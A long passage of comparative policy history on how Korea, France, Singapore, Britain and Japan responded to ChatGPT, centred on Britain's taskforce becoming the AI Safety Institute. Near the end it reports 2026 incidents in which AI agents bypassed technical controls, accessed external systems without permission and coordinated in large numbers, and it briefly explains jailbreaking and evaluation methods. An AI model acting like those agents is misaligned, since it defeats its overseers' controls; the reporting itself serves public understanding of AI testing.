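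The government now began to pay directly for training, which the 2023 plan had hardly done. In April 2025 it asked parliament for about 1.8 trillion won in extra AI spending, most of it (1.46 trillion won) for 10,000 GPUs. Another 157.6 billion won was for renting 2,000 GPUs from private owners for a project called World Best LLM, according to the government's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). After a change of president in June, the new government continued the project as the national AI foundation model project. Five teams would compete in elimination rounds to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

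The contest soon became controversial. Naver, the best-known Korean developer, was eliminated in the first round in January 2026 after it emerged that its entry used a component from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, which the ministry considered incompatible with an independent Korean model. Using such a component was sensible by the industry's ordinary standards, but the ministry was testing for independence as well as quality, and the two goals conflicted.

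In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 available points, with 35 awarded by experts and 25 by users. The index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that 4 points separated first from last on benchmarks and 5 on the user tests, and that officials judged Motif's model less usable. Motif objected, but the result did not change. The weighting is defensible if the purpose is to get companies and public bodies to use the models, but it is harder to reconcile with a target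 defined by the performance of the world's leading models.

Each surviving team received GPU time worth about 40 billion won for six months. Yoon Hee-jung (2026), a reporter for the news site Wikitree, put the whole project at 530 billion won. She also described a government plan to offer everyone in the country a free Korean AI service by the end of 2026, to create demand that a national model might not otherwise have.

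In August 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and by September the ministry was reviewing its own design. Officials said Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed that April, had changed the competition. On 2 October they announced a separate frontier AI project to compete with the best Chinese open models, with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, twelve times the sum in the 2023 plan. This time the state would take shares, possibly in a new company formed with the leading developers, and private partners would have to match its money. The ministry intended to invite bids in December, after parliament passed the 2027 budget, and to choose where to invest around February (Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*).

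The 2025 project continues alongside it. Two finalists, due in February 2027, may either join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Bae argues that industry does not always need a huge model and often does better with one chosen for cost, speed and security. That purpose is reasonable and close to that of the flagship projects of 2023, but it is not the one the contest started with. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the 2025 project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and warned against paying twice for the same data. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the explanation that the world had changed, saying that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote, as quoted by Nam Hyun-woo (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions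 own blueprint*.

Han is right that progress abroad was predictable, and a target tied to the frontier was bound to rise as foreign models improved. The contest still produced trained engineers, usable models and a large body of public data. Developers in the frontier project can start from these, which they could not have done in 2023.

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, grew out of a separate process from the 2023 hyperscale plan and neither funded nor repealed it. Members of parliament had introduced AI bills from 2020 onwards, and a subcommittee merged several of them on 14 February 2023, two months before the plan. That parliament ended without passing the merged bill, and the next one adopted a new version in December 2024. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets further duties for "high-impact" uses and the largest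 models. Fines are small, at most 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

The act also requires the government to write a national AI plan every three years. The first, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and lists "securing AI models" as one of twelve fields. The April 2023 plan therefore has no direct successor. Its data, chip and public-sector programmes continue under other names, and the model projects of 2025 and 2026 added model development, which the 2023 plan had left to companies.

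### France: research centres and a private champion

The French government's first step came in February 2023, when Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, asked the national digital ethics committee for advice on generative AI. The committee replied in July with recommendations on design and governance. One was that developers put watermarks, hidden statistical patterns, into generated text so that people could distinguish it from human writing.

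On 14 June, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, Macron announced €500 million to create university centres called AI "clusters", and said he wanted two or three of them to be among the best in the world. In May 2024 the government chose nine and gave them €360 million. Four were the AI institutes that the state had set up under its 2018 strategy, so much of the response to ChatGPT expanded an existing network. The clusters train students and fund research across AI, and were not expected to produce a French equivalent of ChatGPT.

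The state also spent about €40 million on adding 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips to Jean Zay, the supercomputer used to train BLOOM. It is free for academic researchers and for start-ups that publish their results. The facility is useful, but leading companies were by then training models on tens of thousands of such chips.

France relied on a private company for a national model. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. In June they raised €105 million, mostly from private investors and partly from the state investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral published the weights of its first model that September. The model was small, with about 7 billion parameters, but scored higher on common tests than an open Meta model nearly twice its size.

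On 19 September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee of experts on generative AI, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its members included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive; Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it; and researchers from Meta and Google. The committee reported in March 2024 with 25 recommendations. It asked for about €5 billion a year of public funding for five years and a €10 billion investment fund combining public and private money. Each year's public funding would be ten times what Macron had announced in June. The state never committed public funds on that scale. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 Macron instead announced €109 billion of investment in France, nearly all of it private and most of it for data centres.

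France's interest in Mistral also shaped its position on European law. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act focused on uses of AI, such as recruitment or credit scoring. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. Under their proposal, the law would still regulate uses of AI, while developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first.

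The proposal had a serious argument behind it. Regulators cannot easily judge a model's risk without knowing how it will be used, and fixed legal duties weigh more on a company with a few dozen employees than on Google. But exempting the developer would make start-ups that adapt its model responsible for faults from training they had no part in and cannot correct. The French government was also close to one of the companies it wanted to exempt.

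The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December, and France lost the main point. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must also test for serious risks and report incidents. France obtained lighter duties for open-weight models below that threshold, which suited Mistral. Macron complained days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent, but his government voted for the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a model whose weights it kept private. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's open alternative to American companies.

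The duties took effect in August 2025 and do not seem to have held Mistral back. The company was one of the first to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with them, and in September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. France has a national developer at little direct cost to the state, but the state does not control it, and much of the credit belongs to the American laboratories in Paris where its founders had worked.

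### Singapore: a small model for the region

Singapore published its second national AI strategy on 4 December 2023, four years after the first. The first strategy focused on projects in five areas, including health, education and border control. The second aimed to build general capacity by adding computing power and tripling the number of AI practitioners to 15,000.

On the same day, the government announced a language model programme worth S$70 million, about US$52 million, over two years. It extended work begun earlier in the year at AI Singapore, a publicly funded research programme. Engineers there had trained the SEA-LION models from scratch, the larger with 7 billion parameters, on text in eleven languages including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil. By AI Singapore's count, South-East Asian languages made up 13 per cent of the training text, compared with 0.5 per cent for Meta's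 Llama 2.

Singapore had a stronger linguistic reason than Korea to build its own models, because few companies had a commercial reason to build good ones for languages such as Lao or Khmer. Domestic demand was weaker than in Korea, however, since Singaporeans mostly work in English, which ChatGPT handled well. The programme was partly a service to neighbouring countries, and AI Singapore gave the models away.

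In 2024 the engineers switched to taking open-weight models from Meta and Google and training them further on regional text, and in November 2025 they released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. This let them keep up with much larger developers on a small budget. Singapore treated this as good engineering, whereas Naver lost its place in the Korean contest in January 2026 for the same kind of borrowing. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION. Another public research agency, A*STAR, used money from the programme for MERaLiON, which processes speech, including the mixture of English, Malay and Chinese that many Singaporeans speak.

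In January 2026 Singapore's government committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research until 2030. That is over fourteen times the budget of the 2023 language model programme, but it covers AI research as a whole.

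## Britain's taskforce turns from building models to testing them, March to November 2023

Britain began 2023 with an aim similar to Korea's and France's. In March ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, and in April they gave it £100 million to build up British capability and bring such models into public services. By November the same team had become a research institute that tested other developers' models, mostly American, for dangerous abilities. The institute was the first public body of its kind, and several other countries copied it. Building British capability went back to being routine work for government departments.

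### How the purpose changed on paper

Ministers first announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and defence policy. Their choice of document suggests they saw foundation models as a strategic technology. In the Budget two days later, the government promised around £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and an AI Research Resource for British scientists to share.

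The UK government announced the taskforce's own funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The money would pay for infrastructure for foundation models and procurement for public services, to create openings for British companies. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities and expected the first public-service pilots within six months. They hoped for faster diagnoses in hospitals and more teaching time in schools, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the country's productivity growth. The taskforce would also help direct the Budget's computing money towards foundation models.

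Safety was already part of this plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems. But she valued safety mainly because people and businesses would use models they trusted. The spending ministers described in April did not include testing foreign companies' models for catastrophic risks.

On 18 June the government named a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers put safety research first, describing it as a key focus in the months before a global AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. They still mentioned building British capability, but no longer pilots or procurement.

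The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Its first progress report, published that day, defined its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The older aims remained in place for a few more weeks. On 19 September ministers told MPs and peers that the team would also strengthen British AI capability and deliver uses for frontier models in the public sector, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The six-month deadline for the first pilots passed in October, and neither of the taskforce's progress reports that autumn described a pilot.

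The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, and ministers divided its work. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, gave the Institute the research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would keep the "policy functions" of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Main task | British capability and public services |
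|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Ministers announce a taskforce | Bring government and industry together on foundation models | Central |
| 24 April | £100 million | Infrastructure, procurement and safe adoption | Central, with pilots due in six months |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair | Safety research before the summit | Still an aim, without pilots or procurement |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate risks from the most advanced models | Still an aim in ministers' statement to Parliament |
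| 2 November | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, safety research and sharing information | Handed to the department |

The government changed how it described both the team and its £100 million. In April it said the money was for infrastructure and procurement. In November it cited the same sum as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. It also promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

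### A research team inside a ministry

Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. These ties gave the team unusual influence for its size, but it was legally part of the technology secretary's department. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied.

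Ministers said they had modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which chose and bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. That model suited the April plan, which was to buy infrastructure and services. It suited a research laboratory less well, although Hogarth did get the same freedom to move quickly. He had investments in the industry, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

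Hiring was the hardest part. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Companies paid far more than the civil service could. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it could attract researchers only through its mission, as the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, came from the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

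Hogarth measured progress by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from Rajkumar's three years to more than 50 by 7 September, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 in *Frontier AI Taskforce* on 30 October. This was very fast growth for a government, but the measure does not show how many people were on the team, how many worked full time or how long they would stay. Ten researchers with 15 years each would produce the same total as 50 with three each. Hogarth also did not explain what counted as experience in frontier AI, a term hardly used a few years earlier.

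The next report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), made the measure easier to interpret by also giving the number of researchers. It put the total at 168 years of experience in January and said that the Institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, which would be about seven years each. A team of that size gains nearly six years of experience every three months without hiring anyone. Chowdhury, whose appointment Hogarth had announced in October, had by then stepped back, and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped to set up the team, was returning to academic work. By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting the number of people instead, which was more than 30.

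The team also relied on outside organisations for skills that a new government team could not hire in a few weeks, and by the end of October it had 11 partners. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and operate without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research on models that might deceive their users. An advisory board of seven included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, three senior national security officials and a doctor, but nobody from competition policy, consumer protection or the trade unions.

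The researchers first used computing systems that they set up with Downing Street's data science team. The taskforce also helped the department and the University of Bristol establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, to which the Institute later got priority access. These machines were for experiments on models, such as training them further or studying their inner workings.

The taskforce's testing depended on access to the companies' models. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Early access would let testers find a problem before the public has the model, but priority access could mean only a generous usage allowance on a model already on sale. The government did not announce how long before release the companies would share a model, or what they would do if the test results were bad.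 In September the taskforce described "deep model access" as a firm commitment, but in October it was still working with the companies to secure it. In November the government said only that it would seek the same access for the Institute.

### Evaluations and their limits

An evaluation usually starts with a harm someone could do, such as breaking into a company's network. Testers divide this into tasks they can score, then run the model on each one many times, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They may compare its results with those of beginners and experts to judge how much it would help an attacker. Other testers try to jailbreak the model, which means getting round its safeguards, for example by wording a forbidden request so that the model does not refuse it.

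The Institute planned to look at four areas: misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced its first published results, from tests of publicly available models in April 2024. Even basic jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards. Some models had knowledge that could be used for harm but struggled in other areas. The Institute also publicly released its testing software, Inspect.

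Such tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool, which someone may find after release. This is a good reason not to certify any model as safe. The Institute did not plan to do so, and its evaluations had no pass mark.

The Institute had less legal power than its testing required. The government wrote in the founding paper that the Institute was not a regulator, would not decide what regulation should be, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information voluntarily. Unlike Italy's data protection authority, the Institute could not stop or delay a model, even if it found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could only tell the company and ministers, and ministers had no special power to stop the release either.

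### Why testing replaced building

Ministers never presented the move towards testing as a change of purpose. In November they still described the taskforce's overall aim as the safe and reliable development of advanced AI. Several explanations fit the dates, and more than one could be true.

One explanation is that advisers persuaded the Prime Minister. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, was advising on the taskforce from April and later helped to prepare the summit. Hogarth called for companies to slow a race towards "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay on 13 April. But this was two months before his appointment, so ministers knew his views and probably chose him partly because of them. The most direct evidence is Hogarth's statement that Rajkumar materially influenced many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety, although this is a colleague's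 tribute and does not mention the April plan.

Critics pointed out that two of the taskforce's partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with links to the effective altruism movement and a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI. But the taskforce announced these partnerships in September, after ministers had changed course, so they are better evidence of which experts it trusted than of why the change happened.

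Company leaders had a chance to influence the taskforce's turn from building models to testing them. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, between the April and June announcements, and within three weeks they had promised access to their models. Voluntary tests would suit them better than binding rules, but they had little to fear from a British model built on a budget of £100 million. Their influence therefore better explains why the testing was voluntary than why the taskforce stopped building models.

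Public warnings about AI had also increased. In March thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May so he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the three company heads Sunak had met, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The March letter did not prevent the April plan, so the later warnings from inside the industry probably mattered more.

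The government's own announcements most clearly support diplomatic ambition as the explanation for the turn to testing. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, and told a London audience five days later that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. In the release on 18 June, ministers tied the safety research directly to the summit and quoted President Biden's view that Britain was well placed to lead. Britain had left the European Union and had no part in writing the AI Act. A summit needed a subject that might attract the United States, China and the EU, and preventing disasters was easier to agree on than trade or privacy.

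Cost also helps explain the turn to testing. Britain's £100 million would have made it a small competitor to companies with billions of dollars if it had built models, but made it the world's largest public funder of AI safety. The companies would also open their models more readily to a tester than to a competitor. Most likely, advisers offered Sunak a role that Britain could afford, the warnings in May made it respectable, and the summit gave it a deadline. In Donelan's view, ChatGPT was behind all of this. She called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the Institute's founding paper.

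### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It had five official objectives, all about frontier AI: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, measures companies should take, joint research, and examples of how safe AI could do good. The taskforce opened the summit with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of control and unpredictable progress. Before the summit, ministers had published a paper on AI risks that drew on previously classified information.

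On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included the United States, China and all eight countries compared here. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. The declaration contained no obligations or deadlines, so its main achievement was getting rival governments to accept the same description of the problem. The G7 had published a code of conduct for developers two days earlier.

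On the second day, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. This agreement covered a smaller group of governments, which did not include China. The countries at the summit also commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, modelled on the United Nations climate panel's reports. Bengio chaired it, the Institute provided its staff, and an interim version appeared in May 2024.

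The companies were slow to keep their promise. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the Institute had begun testing models before release, but in May he could cite only one such model, which he did not name. Late that year the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. By then the two institutes belonged to an international network of such bodies, along with Japan and Canada.

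### The dispute over frontier risk

Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They argued that the guest list favoured a few large companies and gave hardly any voice to people already affected by AI, for example through automated hiring or police surveillance. The agenda supports their complaint. Although the demonstrations included harm to society, the official aim was to discuss risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, and many of the systems that decide who gets a job or a loan are much simpler.

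Ministers could reply that existing regulators were already dealing with such harms. On 18 September 2023, for instance, the Competition and Markets Authority published an initial review of foundation models that considered whether a few companies might come to control the market. But no regulator was testing models for their usefulness to terrorists. Donelan (2023) added, in the letter *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that only governments could run some of these tests, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge and private testers might face legal trouble. The letter was addressed to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.

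Stowell's committee published its report on large language models on 2 February 2024. It concluded that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and might miss what Stowell called an "AI goldrush". The peers thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and distracted from more immediate dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. They wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to guard against regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the companies' point of view. They also asked the government to consider commissioning its own language model to run on secure public computers, which was close to the taskforce's original purpose.

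The government set out its wider policy four days later, in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper. It promised £10 million to help regulators build expertise and about £90 million for research centres, and it described for the first time how binding rules for the most powerful models might work. The government defended this balance between safety and opportunity in its formal reply to the committee that spring. Stowell remained dissatisfied, above all about copyright. She contrasted the government's allocation of roughly £400 million to the Institute with the failure of its talks between AI companies and the owners of the books, music and images used to train their models.

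The critics were right that present harms received less money and attention. The Institute had included bias, discrimination and psychological harm in its first plans, but its work on them became a lower priority. When the Labour government renamed the Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

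Later events gave less support to the criticism that frontier risk was a distraction. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan 2026), the minister for AI told Parliament that in several incidents that summer, AI agents had bypassed technical controls or accessed external systems without permission. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated with each other for several days. All of this happened during testing or development, and standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented it. But to understand such incidents in 2026, a government needed people who had spent years studying them, and Britain had those people because its taskforce turned to testing models in 2023.

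The warning about dependence on companies also looks sound, because a body that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she objected to Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests.

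### The Institute in 2026

The Institute has become one of the best-regarded bodies of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with bringing skilled engineers into government at below-market salaries. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its Inspect software. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

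One of the incidents that Narayan reported to Parliament was an accident in the Institute's own tests, where researchers had deliberately given an agent access to the internet. The Institute stopped the work, published its investigation and began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. As models become more capable, testing them is becoming a security risk in itself.

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the Institute still has no legal power to make a company share one. This mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026),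 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, so the request may not fully explain its refusal.

The Trump administration dropped the request after 17 days (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the Institute was evaluating the latest models. He could only urge developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). In 2023 Britain's access to models had seemed to depend on the companies' goodwill, but the American government could interrupt it too.

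The Institute's influence within Britain has grown. At the end of November 2026, its directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

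Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Like Sunak's plan in 2023, Burnham's involves a British summit that draws on the expertise of British testers. The American president is less willing this time, since Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

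### The April 2023 aim returns

The exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh was part of the work that the department kept in November 2023. The new Labour government shelved it in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had not set aside the money, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. In an action plan written for the government in January 2025, Clifford recommended a new unit to support British AI companies, and this became Sovereign AI.

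The unit invests in start-ups as a venture capital fund would, and in August 2026 it also began to act as a customer. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* has the same sum, interest in public procurement and aim of helping domestic companies as the April 2023 announcement. The first four competitions are for NHS productivity, more efficient computing, defence systems and the security of AI agents. Winners keep their intellectual property, and some can be paid in advance, because small companies often lack the cash to take on public contracts.

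Burnham's own AI Taskforce, announced on 24 July 2026, takes up the public-service part of the old plan. It is meant to spread AI through the public sector and promote growth, and ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce. He reports directly to the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved into the same central office.

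Together the two bodies revive most of the April 2023 aim. But ministers then spoke of making Britain a world leader in foundation models themselves, whereas Sovereign AI's competitions pay for demonstration products, most of which can run on somebody else's model. This form of sovereign capability is cheaper and more realistic, but it would not have helped the Institute in September 2026, when the models it wanted to test belonged to American companies.

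Like Sunak, Burnham has already shifted his attention from AI's economic promise to its dangers. In July he called AI the engine of a new industrial revolution, and four months later he was warning of a dangerous tipping point. A similar shift in 2023 moved the taskforce's money from building models to testing them. The procurement scheme now has its own budget and staff, so British companies should be able to keep their contracts even if the Prime Minister spends most of 2027 on safety.

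## Japan's AI Strategy Council and its revised priorities, April to June 2023

At the end of March 2023, a committee of Japan's ruling party called for a new national AI strategy. The government then asked eight outside experts what its AI policy should be, and they answered in 15 days. By mid-June the cabinet had adopted much the same priorities in its annual policy documents. Funding for computing took longer, and Japan still has no AI law with penalties.

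### From a party draft to cabinet policy

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has led almost every Japanese government since 1955, and its policy committees normally examine bills before the cabinet sends them to parliament. Their papers therefore carry more weight than ordinary lobbying. In early 2023 the party set up a project team on AI under Masaaki Taira, a member of parliament. The team's draft *AI White Paper* (2023), dated 30 March, argued that ChatGPT had begun a new era and that Japan needed a national strategy to match. One expert had told the team that language models could affect nearly all existing white-collar work. The party published the paper in April.

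Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had his own reasons to hurry, as Japan chaired the G7 that year and was about to host its summit in Hiroshima. OpenAI's Sam Altman visited Tokyo in April, and at least six ministers publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT, according to Sim (2023) in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*.

The AI Strategy Team, led by Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Kishida, first met on 24 April. It included officials from the economy, communications and science ministries, the Digital Agency and the privacy commission. According to the minutes, the first meeting lasted 25 minutes and covered the precautions civil servants should take with ChatGPT, how each ministry might use it, and preparations for the G7. The team had met seven times by 12 June, according to a slide from the science ministry, MEXT (2023).

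Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May at a meeting with young entrepreneurs and experts. The Council met two days later and issued its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* on 26 May. The cabinet adopted the Integrated Innovation Strategy on 9 June and its economic and fiscal guidelines a week later. According to Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* (2023), the draft innovation strategy combined support for domestic generative AI with action on copyright, leaks, false information and cyberattacks. These were also the Council's main concerns.

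The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* says that the government had largely carried out the party's 2023 recommendations or was doing so. The party was assessing its own work, and ministries would have done some of this anyway. For example, the economy ministry's first money for AI computing came from a supplementary budget that parliament passed on 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 white paper probably mattered most as a sign that the governing party would support a quick change.

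### Who sat on the Council and what it could decide

The council's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, is a professor at the University of Tokyo and one of Japan's best-known AI researchers. Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance, and Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineer, came from the same university. Three members ran companies: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. The other members were Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, and Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies misinformation. The council had no representatives of consumers or trade unions.

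The Council replaced an earlier panel on AI strategy and advised the prime minister and his ministers, several of whom attended its meetings. It could not spend money, make rules or give a ministry binding orders. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record Kishida's promise to reflect the Council's work in the innovation strategy, the economic guidelines and international rule-making. In the full Japanese text of the Summary, the members called it their view as experts and said they hoped officials would find it useful. Ichikawa writes that the Council "instructed" two ministries in June 2023 to merge their AI guidelines. In practice, it could do this only because the government had already agreed to listen to its advice.

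The Summary is best read as a joint product of the Council's members and the officials who received it. Murai's team discussed it on 15 and 22 May, before he presented a draft to the Council on 26 May. The Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that, after an hour's discussion that evening, the members stayed for another two hours without the ministers to revise the wording.

Some members also had a commercial interest in the subject. On 16 June 2023 the economy ministry approved a subsidy of up to 6.8 billion yen (about $48 million) for Tanaka's company, Sakura Internet, to buy GPUs. The Council did not award this money, and few Japanese cloud companies could have used it. But the minutes do not attribute views to individual members, so readers cannot tell who argued for spending on domestic computing.

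### The Tentative Summary and AI Strategy 2022

The members kept the basis of AI Strategy 2022 and the government's older ethical principles, and organised their own advice around generative AI.

| | AI Strategy 2022 | Tentative Summary, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Emergencies, education and the spread of AI through industry | Generative AI: its risks, use and development |
| Who should build AI | Companies could often buy or borrow it | Japan needs basic development capability of its own |
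| Priority for developing AI | Trained people and three research centres | Computing power and data |
| Attention to risk | Very little | Seven named risks, placed first |
| Approach to rules | Voluntary guidelines | The same, with existing law and new measures if needed |

The risks section of the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* covers leaks of confidential or personal information, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to education, copyright infringement and unemployment. It recommends that developers, providers and users first assess the risks themselves. Where a problem has already appeared, it recommends that the government apply existing laws and guidelines at once and, if these prove inadequate, study what other countries are doing. The council's members also suggested that officials approach the main AI developers directly about transparency. A week later,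 Japan's privacy regulator published its warning to OpenAI.

In the section on use, the members recommended shared data platforms for medicine, nursing care, education, finance and manufacturing. They wanted ministries to try generative AI while taking care with confidential information, and they wanted people of all ages to learn how to use it.

They also argued that Japan had a natural affinity with generative AI, citing its strong research, friendly images of robots, shrinking workforce, need to digitise and creative talent. A labour shortage is a good reason to want AI, but it does not mean that people will use it. In the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, adopted in December 2025, the cabinet admitted that people were still not using AI actively in daily life and work.

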